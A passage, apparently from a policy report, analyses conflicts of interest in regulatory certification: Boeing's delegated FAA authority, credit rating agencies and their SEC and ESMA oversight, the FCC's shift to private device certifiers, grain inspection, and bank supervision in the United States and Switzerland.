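Members of Boeing's unit get their whole salary from the company they check, so their client share is 100 percent. In the simplified model, without a penalty, they would be honest only if exposure were certain. That is too pessimistic, because engineers have professional standards and know that friends and relatives fly on these airplanes. But it suggests that this arrangement relies on their character more than other arrangements do.

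In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39 percent of the company's authorized representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". Some representatives had raised concerns about the MAX inside Boeing but had not told the FAA, and weren't required to. The House committee believed the company's position impaired the representatives' independence.

Boeing has since reorganized the unit. An expert panel required by the 2020 law reported in February 2024 that the change had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings (The Air Current). The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing.

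Pressure on unit members continued. Boeing paid a $3.1 million penalty for 737 violations, including a case in which a Boeing employee pushed a unit member to approve an airplane that the member believed did not comply (Ryan, *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*, 2026). The member refused, which is a good sign, but the fine was a small fraction of the price of one 737.

Replacing the unit with FAA staff would not remove all the pressure. According to the House committee, senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers over rudder cable protection on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's aircraft certification staff, 56 percent thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Boeing had enough influence over FAA managers that having government staff make more of the findings might have changed fewer decisions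 than expected.

### The case for delegation

Supporters of delegation can point to an excellent safety record. By the FAA's figures, deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95 percent in the 20 years before the Lion Air crash. American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while delegation was expanding. These figures show that delegation does not make flying generally dangerous. They are weaker evidence that it works well, because better pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance also reduced accidents. They also leave out the two MAX crashes, which happened abroad to foreign airlines.

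The second argument is that the FAA could never hire enough people. In March 2019 its acting head told senators that doing all the delegated work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year, or $180,000 per employee. Replacing Boeing's 1,500 unit members at the same rate would cost $270 million a year, about 1.4 percent of Boeing's gross profit in 2018. Congress could charge Boeing for this, as it charges reactor owners for the NRC. Finding the people would be much harder, since most people with the right experience already work at Boeing.

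But the FAA could choose a staffing level between 45 employees and 1,500. Quadrupling the Boeing office would cost about $24 million a year at the same rate, roughly half the price of one airliner. The agency could then keep more of the novel findings and recheck a sample of the rest. The inspector general had been warning since 2015 that the FAA had no sound method for deciding how many people it needed to oversee ODAs, so the size of the office was never based on a considered judgment about safety. Staffing is still a problem elsewhere in the agency. In February 2026, the inspector general found that the FAA had too few resources to oversee safety risks at United Airlines (Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026)).

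Speed is the third argument, and the MAX shows why companies value it. The FAA certified the first model in March 2017, about 13 months after its first flight. Two later Boeing airplanes have taken much longer. The 777-9 first flew in January 2020 and the 737-10 in June 2021, and both still faced approval work in the fall of 2026, according to Airways' *Boeing Taps Ackerman to Review Aircraft Certification*. The FAA has delegated less and asked more questions since the crashes, which probably explains some of the delay. But Boeing also had to fix technical problems, including an engine anti-icing system on the 737 that could overheat. The first MAX's 13 months are a poor benchmark, because the process missed a fatal flaw and the FAA then had to ground the airplane for 20 months.

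### How Europe does it

Some form of delegation is normal around the world. *Organisation Designation Authorisation (ODA)*, an article on aviation safety, describes other countries' programs as similar to the American one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also relies heavily on manufacturers' engineers, but under a different legal arrangement. EASA approves a company as a design organization, and the company's engineers verify that its designs comply. Engineers at Airbus, for example, sign for the company and not as EASA's representatives. EASA decides how closely to examine each part of a project according to how novel, complex and critical it is, and accepts the company's statement that the rest complies.

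The European system makes it clearer whom the engineers work for, because no one serves the company and the regulator at once. But it is not obviously more independent in practice, since Airbus pays its engineers as Boeing does, and EASA also depends on the company to explain which parts of a design are risky. Europe has a dominant manufacturer too, and Airbus had no crisis like the MAX in those years, which is evidence against blaming concentration alone. However, a comparison of two companies can't show whether EASA's method made the difference.

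Having two capable regulators may matter more. Before the crashes, EASA largely accepted the FAA's work on the MAX, just as the FAA largely accepted EASA's work on Airbus designs. Afterwards, EASA insisted on its own review, which covered other safety-critical flight controls as well as MCAS. It let the airplane return about two months after the FAA did. A foreign regulator has its own engineers and little reason to protect Boeing, so it can provide the independent recheck that is hard to find in a country with one manufacturer. But it needs access to the company's data and must be willing to delay an ally's main exporter.

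## Credit rating agencies as private certifiers and as inspected firms

Credit rating agencies, unlike the Boeing employees who certify Boeing's airplanes, are separate companies from the borrowers they grade, but the borrowers choose and pay them. An agency grades a bond or a company from AAA, the safest, down to D, for one that has defaulted. Grades of BBB− and above count as "investment grade". Many pension funds are allowed to buy only investment-grade bonds, and insurers must hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so a good rating works much like a certificate.

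The government also inspects the agencies themselves. Only ten had registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) by the end of 2024. According to the SEC (2025), S&P, Moody's and Fitch accounted for 94 percent of outstanding ratings at the end of 2023 and 92 percent of that year's revenue. The industry therefore offers evidence on both private certifiers with thousands of clients and government inspectors with ten firms to inspect.

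### Why the borrower pays

Agencies first sold their ratings to investors, who could easily pass them on to people who hadn't paid. In the late 1960s and early 1970s the agencies began charging the borrower, or issuer, instead. Bush explains in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* that this solved the free-riding problem and gave agencies access to information that issuers had not published. Charging issuers also gave agencies a reason to please the companies they grade.

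For an ordinary corporate bond, the temptation is small. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reports that in 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425 percent of the amount borrowed. At that rate, the fee on a $500 million bond was about $212,000. Moody's, a similar agency, had revenue of $2.26 billion in 2007, more than ten thousand times as much.

Rating mortgage securities was a different business. An investment bank bought thousands of home loans, pooled them, and sold claims on the pool in slices called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first, so the top one could get an AAA rating even if many of the loans were poor. The agency's model determined how large the AAA tranche could be, and a larger AAA tranche meant more profit for the bank. In July 2008, SEC examiners reported on a sample of 642 deals backed by subprime mortgages, which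 are loans to people with weak credit. Twelve banks had arranged about 80 percent of the deals, an average of nearly 7 percent each, so an agency that annoyed one of them could lose many future fees.

### Shopping for a rating

An issuer may be able to ask several agencies for a preliminary view and then pay only for the ratings it likes. This is called rating shopping, and it inflates ratings even when every agency is honest. Suppose each agency is right on average but makes random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one grade. The better of two ratings is then 0.56 grades too high on average, and the best of three is 0.85 grades too high.

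The bias grows in proportion to the errors, so firms gain most from shopping where agencies disagree most. Becker and Milbourn cite a model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which more complex securities lead to more shopping. Even if every certifier were honest, certificates could still be lenient if firms could hide unfavorable results.

Corporate issuers have little chance to shop for a favorable rating, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially every taxable corporate bond sold to the public in the United States, whether or not the company pays. Companies' public accounts give the agencies enough information to do so. With mortgage securities, the bank could prevent an unwelcome rating by withholding the loan data. The SEC later required banks to share that data with agencies they had not hired, but those agencies rarely rated the securities because they had little reason to work unpaid. Unrequested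 ratings therefore require both access to the data and someone to pay for the work.

### Did bigger clients get better ratings?

He, Qian and Strahan (2012), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, compared mortgage securities that large and small issuers sold between 2000 and 2006. They couldn't directly observe whether a rating was too generous, so they looked at what investors paid. In the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields on large issuers' securities than on similar ones from small issuers. The prices of large issuers' securities later fell further, mainly for those sold during the boom. Investors apparently suspected that large issuers were getting inflated ratings but didn't demand enough extra yield to protect themselves.

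In *Structured debt ratings*, Efing and Hau (2015) tested whether rating agencies rated structured debt deals more favorably when the issuer brought them more business. Because each deal has many tranches with different grades, they gave it a single score based on how the grades are spread out below the AAA cut-off. They controlled for many measures of risk and for fixed differences between issuers. The second control makes it harder to argue that the biggest clients simply put together safer deals.

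Efing and Hau found that agencies published better ratings for issuers that gave them more business. The effect was larger for very complex deals and during the credit boom. An earlier version of the paper covered European deals and found the effect especially strong for those with the worst collateral, where a generous rating was most dangerous.

The link could also run the other way, with issuers sending more work to agencies that already rated them generously. Both explanations depend on the issuer's freedom to choose its agency. If a regulator chose the agency instead, neither would apply, so which explanation is correct matters less for policy than for economics.

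Differences between kinds of bond support the same conclusion. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study by Cornaggia and colleagues of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. Structured securities, which include mortgage securities, were the agency's largest source of revenue between 2000 and 2008. They also defaulted unusually often for their grade. This is weaker evidence, because the collapse in house prices hit nearly all mortgage deals at once and a forecast can be badly wrong without being biased. The errors were enormous, though. Bae, Driss and Roberts quote a finding that by June 2009, S&P had downgraded 90 percent of the collateralized debt obligations issued with AAA ratings from 2005 to 2007. These securities often repackaged tranches of mortgage deals.

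These studies support the prediction that a large client share makes a certifier less honest, and they suggest that the share need not be very large. The biggest banks each supplied well under a fifth of the agencies' mortgage business, and an even smaller share of their total revenue. In the simplified model of the honesty threshold, a certifier with a client share of 7 percent stays honest if the chance of exposure is at least 7 percent, because it loses everything if exposed.

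The three largest rating agencies lost little business after their mistake was exposed. According to the SEC, their share of outstanding ratings fell only from 98.8 percent in 2007 to 94.15 percent in 2023. All three had made the same mistake, so issuers had no better-known agency to turn to, and many investment contracts specify the big three's ratings. When there are few certifiers, one may survive a scandal because its rivals made the same mistake.

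### What happened when Fitch expanded

Moody's and S&P dominated corporate ratings until Fitch became a serious competitor, partly by buying two smaller agencies in 2000. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study how Moody's and S&P reacted between 1995 and 2006.

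Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings in industries where Fitch gained market share. When Fitch's share of an industry's ratings was 14 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, about one company in five had a rating one step higher. The effect fell to about one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time and controlled for its finances. The effect was stronger for companies with a lot of debt, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

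The ratings also became less informative. They explained less of the variation in bond yields, and S&P's ratings got worse at predicting default. In one version of the test, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch had a small share, and 2.2 times as likely where it had a large share.

Rating shopping can't explain this, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all these bonds anyway. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, so agencies invested less in keeping one. McLennan and Park proposed the same mechanism for auditors.

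Fitch might instead have expanded in industries where ratings were about to rise for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's growth was unrelated to demand for debt or to industry profits, and they got similar results when they predicted its share from its 1995 position alone. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled differently for unobserved features of each industry and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. The Fitch result is therefore much less secure than the Chilean finding about a second car inspector.

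Results from other markets are mixed. Becker and Milbourn mention a study of insurance companies in which ratings became more informative after S&P began to compete with A.M. Best, the established agency. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that, between 2000 and 2016, S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. The number of certifiers alone is therefore not enough to safely predict the effect of adding another.

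### Where reputation worked

Agencies have always replied that a reputation for accuracy is worth more to them than any client. There is good evidence that this was once largely true for corporate bonds. Covitz and Harrison (2003) reasoned that an agency protecting a client would delay its downgrades until bond prices had already fallen. They studied Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002, when Fitch was still gaining market share, and concluded that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest.

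Reputation was a stronger check on corporate bond ratings because each client mattered little to the agencies, anyone could read the companies' accounts, and the agencies had decades of defaults to check their grades against. Even so, feedback was slow, since only about 1 percent of the companies in Becker and Milbourn's data defaulted within three years and many bonds don't mature for ten or twenty years. Reputation was weakest for mortgage securities, the market that needed it most, because the clients were fewer and larger, the data were private and the track record was short.

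Fast growth made things worse. Moody's revenue grew by about 17 percent a year from 1997 to 2007, with the extra profits concentrated in structured securities. Becker and Milbourn note that in a temporary boom, current fees are large compared with the future business that a good reputation protects. He, Qian and Strahan found that large issuers' ratings looked inflated mainly from 2004 to 2006, which fits this explanation.

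More recent evidence suggests that reputation isn't enough to keep ratings accurate for corporate clients either. Some loans charge a higher interest rate if the borrower's rating falls. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade companies when the downgrade would trigger such an increase. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. The banks that made the loans priced in this conflict of interest more fully than the investors who later bought the loans.

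### The plan for a board to choose the agency

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Senator Al Franken to take the choice of rating agency away from issuers of structured securities. A board under the SEC, with investors in the majority, would have picked the agency that gave each new security its first rating. Issuers would still have paid for that rating and could have bought others, but the agencies would in effect have become appointed certifiers.

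The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that Congress passed that July, required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* page lists a request for comments from May 2011 and a report to Congress from December 2012. The staff recommended a public roundtable, which the SEC held in May 2013, but the SEC never adopted the plan.

Critics argued that the board would have to judge which agencies were competent, that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might mistake the board's choice for a government endorsement of the rating. The first objection is the most serious because the board would have needed years to compare each agency's grades with actual defaults, whereas the colleges in Gujarat rechecked pollution readings within weeks. The board could have started with one type of security and used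 the rest of the market as a comparison group. Nobody tried that, so the ratings industry provides good evidence of the problem that appointment is supposed to solve but no evidence of how well appointment works.

### Government inspection of ten agencies

Dodd-Frank also required the SEC to examine every registered agency at least once a year and to set up an Office of Credit Ratings, which opened in 2012. The office has a few dozen staff, while the ten agencies reported 5,460 analysts, 4,413 of them at the big three. Examiners read a sample of rating files and review eight topics, including conflicts of interest, complaints and whether the agency followed its own methods.

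The law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of credit ratings or the methods behind them. Its staff can therefore check whether an agency followed its own methods, but they do not assess the quality of the methods or the ratings. Congress imposed the ban because a government that could change ratings might protect its own bonds or favored companies. But the ban also means that the SEC can find conflicts of interest without being able to determine how they affected the ratings.

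In 2024 the examiners reported 25 apparent breaches at eight of the ten agencies. They also reported that one agency, which may or may not have been among the eight, appeared not to comply with an earlier SEC order. They considered three of the 25 breaches serious:

- An analyst at one of the big three voted on a company's rating while owning its securities. The agency reported the case itself and fired the analyst.
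- A medium-sized agency left out part of its own methodology when it rated one company, and didn't notice for about five years.
- A senior employee who sold ratings at a small agency talked to an analyst about the need to change numerous ratings, and a hastily arranged committee meeting followed. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings.

The year before, the examiners had also objected that a small agency's performance measures rewarded analysts for speed without regard to quality, and the agency dropped the measures. Examiners had found in 2022 that another small agency didn't seem to gather all the important facts before issuing a rating, and it had still not fixed the problem.

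Agencies' compliance has shown some signs of progress since the early examinations. In 2013, according to Carrier Management (2013), all three large agencies and six smaller ones kept inadequate records of rating actions, and four smaller ones failed to separate their analysts from their sales staff. In 2024, examiners found incomplete or missing rating records at three agencies and one case of a salesperson getting involved in ratings. The two years aren't strictly comparable, because examiners choose different files and topics each time, but annual visits seem fairly good at getting agencies to follow procedures.

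The SEC's reports do not name the agencies, so an investor who read about the analyst's vote couldn't tell whether it happened at S&P, Moody's or Fitch. By contrast, the NRC publishes its findings about each plant. Anonymity may make agencies more willing to report their own mistakes, but it also protects them from the reputational damage that is supposed to keep certifiers honest.

Fines have been small relative to the agencies' revenue. In September 2024, six agencies agreed to pay a total of more than $49 million because they had not preserved messages that employees sent through private messaging. Moody's and S&P paid $20 million each, less than three days of each firm's 2023 ratings revenue. The large penalties for the mortgage ratings came from lawsuits by the Justice Department and the states. S&P settled for about $1.4 billion in 2015 and Moody's for about $860 million in 2017, roughly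 a decade after most of the ratings in question. Herpfer and Maturana found that these settlements did not stop agencies from inflating ratings.

The SEC could also suspend an agency, but as with Boeing, the regulator's toughest penalties are much harder to use on a firm that the market needs. S&P issued half of all outstanding ratings, and the SEC has suspended it from rating only one kind of commercial mortgage security, for a year, in 2015. In 2013 the SEC barred Egan-Jones, a much smaller agency, from rating government and asset-backed securities for at least 18 months.

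### A limit on client share

An SEC rule bars a rating agency from issuing a rating at the request of a client that provided 10 percent or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous fiscal year. The rule, like the Australian guideline for auditors, would be unworkable for a certifier whose only income came from an industry of six firms.

A limit on the share of revenue a rating agency may earn from one client is already awkward for new agencies, which start with few clients. The SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices* lists temporary exemptions in 2008, 2011, 2013 and 2015, including one for Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), now one of the larger challengers to the big three. The limit conflicts with the goal of having more certifiers, so the regulator has to tolerate some dependence while a new certifier grows, which is also when losing a client would hurt it most.

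### Supervision in Europe

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has directly supervised rating agencies in the European Union since July 2011, funded by fees from the agencies. EU law also bars ESMA from interfering with the content of ratings. But the law requires agencies to use rigorous methods and test them against past experience, so ESMA has more scope than the SEC to question a method that doesn't work. In 2013 the EU also introduced a limited form of rotation, under which an agency can rate new repackaged securitizations based on the same originator's assets for at most four years, with some exceptions.

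ESMA's fines have been smaller still. It fined Fitch about €5.1 million in 2019 over ratings of companies linked to one of Fitch's shareholders, and Moody's about €3.7 million in 2021 for similar failures. EU law caps the basic fine for each serious breach at €750,000 before adjustments, which is a small amount for a company with billions in revenue.

Some evidence suggests that supervision has affected ratings as well as paperwork. The study of government ratings found that greater regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to gain market share. But that pressure included lawsuits and new laws as well as inspections, so the study can't show how much the inspectors contributed.

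### Private credit

Private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and other non-bank lenders make directly to companies, is the latest test of both the agencies and their inspectors. Agencies often rate these loans privately, showing the grade only to the borrower and selected investors. Insurers use private ratings to work out how much capital regulators require them to hold (Structured Finance Association, *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows*, 2025).

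Small and medium-sized agencies, which have fewer staff and clients than the dominant big three, issue more than 80 percent of the private ratings on insurers' investments. Egan-Jones and KBRA account for most of them.

Investors may not insist on accuracy here either. A high rating lets an insurer set aside less capital for a loan it holds, and lets the borrower borrow more cheaply. The people who would bear the loss, such as policyholders, don't choose the agency and can't see the rating. Making investors pay for ratings instead of issuers, a popular proposal, would not help much when investors also want leniency.

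Staffing at Egan-Jones also raises doubts about its expertise. At the end of 2023 the firm had 14,249 ratings outstanding and 20 analysts, including nine supervisors. That is more than 700 ratings per analyst, compared with about 127 at KBRA and about 645 at S&P. But 85 percent of S&P's ratings were on government securities, where a single city or state may have many bonds. Excluding those ratings, S&P had 98 per analyst. These ratios are only a rough guide because some ratings take far less work than others.

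In March 2026 the SEC also questioned whether Egan-Jones had the financial and managerial resources "to consistently produce credit ratings with integrity", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026). Egan-Jones had applied to rate government and asset-backed securities again, and the SEC said it would decide by August 12. Egan-Jones later published a response outlining its "path to registration", so it evidently had not received approval. It was still registered to rate companies and insurers. The SEC could thus act on its doubts most easily when Egan-Jones asked for new permission.

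According to a Financial Times headline, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned in October 2025 that ratings of private loans may be "systemically" inflated. The agency Scope Ratings included the article in a set it sent to ESMA (2026). Scope competes with other small agencies, so it had an interest in drawing attention to the warning.

Fitch's default rate for companies with private credit also rose, from 8.1 percent in 2024 to a record 9.2 percent in 2025, according to The Star's *US private credit defaults hit record 9.2%* (2026). Of the 302 companies Fitch counted in 2025, 28 defaulted, and most of those were small companies earning $25 million a year or less. The high rate shows that the loans are risky, but not that the ratings were wrong, because an accurate agency would have given many of these companies poor grades.

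KBRA defends its private ratings by pointing out that it uses the same staff and methods for them as for public ones. It also reports that, from 2011 to mid-2025, its private ratings of structured securities scored 97.7 percent on its stability measure, against 96 percent for public ones. But stable ratings aren't necessarily accurate, because an agency that was slow to downgrade its clients would also have stable ratings. GlobalCapital's *SEC Cites Compliance Concerns At Credit Raters* describes an earlier case in which an agency delayed downgrades to give issuers time to restructure their deals.

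Researchers could test corporate ratings because the grades, bond prices and defaults were public. Outsiders can't test most private ratings this way, and SEC examiners who see the files may not judge the grades. The SEC division that oversees private credit funds, which does not inspect rating agencies, also shrank, losing 24 percent of its staff in fiscal year 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Division Overseeing Private Credit Firms Lost 24% of Staff* (2026).

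State insurance regulators have started to check credit ratings themselves. Their national association worried that accepting any SEC-registered agency's rating might amount to "blind reliance", since the SEC doesn't vouch for the ratings. In August 2024 it adopted a process that lets its own analysts challenge a rating they consider unreasonable and replace it with their own assessment when calculating an insurer's capital. The process lets regulators overrule a private certifier's judgment, but they need analysts who understand the loans well enough to use it.

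## Industries that changed inspectors or sort firms by size

State insurance regulators now overrule some private ratings, but most of the ratings system is unchanged. A few regulators have gone further and changed inspectors altogether. Others sort firms by size, keeping permanent teams at the largest and leaving the rest to occasional visits or private certifiers. These cases come closest to showing how many firms a government can inspect itself, but none was an experiment, and each regulator had several reasons for its choice.

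### Radio devices: from government engineers to private certifiers

The FCC once certified phones and other radio equipment itself. Its *1998 Biennial Regulatory Review* (1998) created the private certifiers that do the work today. The agency expected faster approvals for manufacturers and wanted to move its own staff to enforcement. It also needed a way to accept foreign approvals under new trade agreements. But SEA, a company that commented, predicted that certifiers would retest everything, making approvals slower and more expensive. Bell Atlantic, a phone company, thought foreign certifiers might not be impartial.

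Earlier in 1998, the FCC had already reduced the workload in a simpler way, by letting manufacturers of less risky equipment vouch for their own products. It estimated that this would halve the number of applications. It kept certification for devices that were more likely to break the rules or interfere with safety communications.

By June 2000 the FCC had approved 13 private certifiers, according to *Streamlining the Equipment Authorization Procedure* (2000), but many products still had to go through the agency. eWeek's *Take a Number* (2001) reports that during the handover the agency's laboratory had 14 engineers, with about 700 applications waiting in June 2000 and 271 at the end of April 2001. Phones and other wireless products took 42 days on average, against a goal of 30, and each question about the test results could add a week or two. Most of a phone's sales came in its first six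 months, so delays were costly. If 271 was a typical backlog and 42 days a typical wait, the laboratory was deciding about 2,400 applications a year, or roughly 170 per engineer.

The laboratory was slow partly because it was underfunded. Ninety percent of its equipment was at least ten years old, and only one engineer could measure how much radiation a user's body absorbs from a phone. The FCC could offer new graduates about $31,000 a year, while experienced engineers in industry could earn six figures. Congress had shown little interest in paying for more. Because nobody tried funding government engineers properly, the handover is weak evidence that they couldn't have done the job.

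By fiscal year 2011, private certifiers approved about 98 percent of products, according to the FCC's *Equipment Authorization/ANSI C63* (2013). The FCC still handled a few kinds of device itself, such as transmitters that must avoid radar signals. ARRL, the association of American radio amateurs, opposed letting certifiers approve these too. It said that certifiers had wrongly approved numerous devices, but the FCC replied that ARRL had named only one. In July 2015 the FCC stopped taking applications entirely, under its *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (2015).

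The handover took about 15 years. FCC staff worked out how to test a new kind of device, and largely waited until testing was routine before letting certifiers handle it. Stein and colleagues describe a similar sequence in several other industries, including aviation and health care, where public bodies learned enough from their own inspections to write guidelines that private auditors could later follow.

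The volume has grown greatly since 2001. The FCC's *Application for Equipment Authorization* (2025) estimates 16,535 applications a year from about 7,000 manufacturers and importers, while IB-Lenhardt counted 43,131 certifications in 2025. The larger count is probably more accurate because the FCC seems to reuse its estimate from one filing to the next, though the two may also count changes to existing approvals differently.

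At 170 decisions per engineer, the FCC would need about 250 engineers to issue 43,131 certifications. Their salaries would total about $41 million a year at the pay rate the agency uses in its own estimates. Manufacturers pay private certifiers about $1,000 per review, or $43 million for the same number of reviews. A government laboratory might have handled the work if it could keep such fees and hire the engineers. Even tens of thousands of inspections a year therefore do not rule out an in-house inspectorate, but at that volume it would depend on Congress to keep expanding its staff.

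The large number of firms helps keep the private certifiers honest. Eighteen certifiers were active in 2025, and the biggest issued about one certification in eight. If they shared 7,000 clients equally, each would have nearly 400, and the average client would supply about 0.25% of its certifier's income. In the simplified model of the honesty threshold, a one-in-400 chance of exposure would be enough to keep a certifier honest, even without a penalty.

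Exposing bad approvals depends on someone rechecking the devices, and certifiers do this for the devices they approved themselves. They have had to retest at least 5 percent of them. To prevent manufacturers from supplying specially prepared devices, the rules require them to let the certifier take one from a shop or pick one at random from a factory or warehouse. But the FCC refused to let certifiers test devices that other certifiers had approved, partly because a certifier might use the results to cast doubt on a competitor. The agency estimates that certifiers do about 1,000 checks a year and that it requests about 100 more.

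The FCC said in the 2015 document that its monitoring had found the vast majority of devices compliant, and that most failures came from later changes in manufacturing. But in 2026 it discovered that 40 device approvals had apparently relied on identical reports from one laboratory in Shenzhen, often for different products, such as a PC and wireless earbuds. The laboratory admitted submitting falsified reports. Certifiers review the laboratories' measurements, so at least one certifier had accepted paperwork that should have looked suspicious.

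The agency now wants a more active role. In April 2026 the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026) ordered new procedures for market checks and directed staff to publish significant failures. By then the agency had stopped recognizing 23 laboratories that it judged to be under a foreign adversary's control, according to the draft order. It based that decision on security, not on a finding of bad testing. But American laboratories tested only 3.6 percent of newly approved devices in 2024, so the private system has left the United States heavily dependent on testers abroad.

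All this takes few public employees. The FCC estimates that its staff spend about 12,300 hours a year answering inquiries and handling market checks, roughly the work of seven people. Stein and colleagues independently arrived at seven people at the FCC, plus one at the federal laboratory that accredits testers.

### Grain: from private inspectors to government ones

American grain inspection moved in the opposite direction. A 1916 law set federal grades for grain, but the licensed inspectors who graded it worked for states, local boards of trade or private companies, and grain companies paid for their services. In 1975 federal prosecutors began charging inspectors at Gulf Coast ports with taking bribes to approve dirty ships for loading and to inflate grain grades. Investigators also found exporters loading less grain than they had sold. Prosecutors charged dozens of people, and several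 large exporting companies pleaded guilty or no contest.

GAO recommended in February 1976 that federal employees take over nearly all grain inspection. Congress went only part of the way in the United States Grain Standards Act of 1976, which set up the Federal Grain Inspection Service in the Department of Agriculture to inspect and weigh grain at export ports. Some state agencies could continue to do this work at the ports under federal supervision. Private and state agencies kept the job inland, with stricter rules against conflicts of interest.

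The line Congress drew between port and inland elevators roughly matches the number of firms. About six companies handled most grain exports, through several dozen port elevators, while thousands of elevators stored grain inland. But the ports were also where the scandal happened and the most was at stake. A foreign buyer usually had to accept the certificate issued at loading as final, so it had little recourse if the grain was bad. It is therefore unclear from this case whether the small number of firms or the high stakes mattered more.

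No scandal of that size has followed, which suggests that government employees were harder to bribe or easier to supervise. Foreign buyers still complained about quality in the 1980s, largely because the official grades allowed exporters to blend poor grain with good, which even honest inspectors could not prevent.

Relying on a single inspector can also halt exports. During a labor dispute in 2014, Washington State's inspectors stopped going to a grain terminal in Vancouver, Washington, because they feared for their safety, and the federal inspection service declined to replace them. The terminal could not export grain normally for several weeks. A firm with a choice of private certifiers could have called another one.

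### Banks that get their own inspectors

The United States has more than 4,000 banks. Federal law requires an on-site examination of each every 12 months, or every 18 months for a healthy bank with less than $3 billion in assets. The largest banks get permanent teams. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight most important bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. That was 120 to 160 people in total, about as many as the NRC has resident inspectors.

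These teams mostly read the banks' internal reports and meet their managers to judge whether each bank controls its own risks. Because there are eight broadly similar banks, the Federal Reserve can also compare them, which the FAA can't do with Boeing. For example, the Federal Reserve's stress tests estimate each bank's losses in the same hypothetical recession.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, tested whether extra attention from supervisors makes banks safer. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and its records of working hours show that supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in their own district, even after accounting for size and risk. A bank among the largest few in one district might be the same size as a bank that ranks much lower in another. Hirtle and colleagues compared matched pairs of this kind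 and found that the banks with more attention held less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

This is some of the best evidence that intensive government inspection works, because it compares otherwise similar firms that receive more or less inspection. But the method can't cover the very largest banks. They would rank at the top of any district, so there is no similar bank with less inspection to compare them with.

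Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, also found that supervision reduces risk and has large economies of scale. A bank with twice the assets needs less than twice the supervisors' time. Watching a few big firms should therefore take less time than watching many small ones that do the same total business. But after the 2008 financial crisis the Federal Reserve moved supervisors toward the largest banks, and Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that this raised average risk across all banks because the others got less attention.

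Size tiers also work badly for firms that grow quickly. Silicon Valley Bank's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, and in February 2021 the Federal Reserve moved the bank to its supervisory group for large banks. The Fed did not issue the bank's first ratings under the stricter system until August 2022. The bank failed in March 2023 with 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as its peers. A growing firm may need the stricter inspectors well before it reaches the size threshold.

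### Banks that can choose their regulator

Government inspectors can face the same pressure as private certifiers. American banks can switch regulators by changing their charter, and some regulators are funded by fees from the banks they supervise. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, got 12 to 15 percent of its revenue from one of them, Washington Mutual, according to a 2011 Senate investigation. The SEC's limit for a rating agency's revenue from a single client is 10 percent. The office's examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008 but did little to force it to improve. The bank collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the office.

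Kisin and Manela found a wider pattern in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*: banks that paid more in fees faced more lenient supervision and took more risk. They separated the effect of the fee from the effect of a bank's size by using the points in regulators' fee schedules where the rate changes. Fees are safer where firms can't switch to another regulator, as with the NRC.

In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used a rule under which federal and state examiners take turns at many of the same banks, on a schedule the banks don't control. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. Banks in states with more lenient examiners were more likely to fail. The study found no sign that state examiners were hoping for jobs in the industry. They seemed to care more about the local economy, and some had fewer resources. Two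 public inspectorates can therefore differ in strictness as much as a public and a private one might. The same design would be a good test of a private certifier if a law made the certifier take turns with government staff at the same firms.

### Audit firms as bank inspectors in Switzerland

Switzerland is the clearest example of a government that uses private certifiers for many small firms and its own inspectors for a few large ones. It has more than 200 banks, and private audit firms do most of the inspecting. Each bank chooses and pays its audit firm, which checks compliance on behalf of FINMA, the national supervisor. For the largest banks, FINMA has a dedicated team and makes its own visits, although audit firms still do some of the work.

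The division doesn't remove the problem of who pays. In 2014 the International Monetary Fund recommended that the banks finance a fund, run by FINMA, to pay for supervisory audits, which would make the auditors something like appointed certifiers. The industry had hundreds of firms, and the average client matters little to a big auditor, but the IMF evidently didn't think that large numbers were enough protection.

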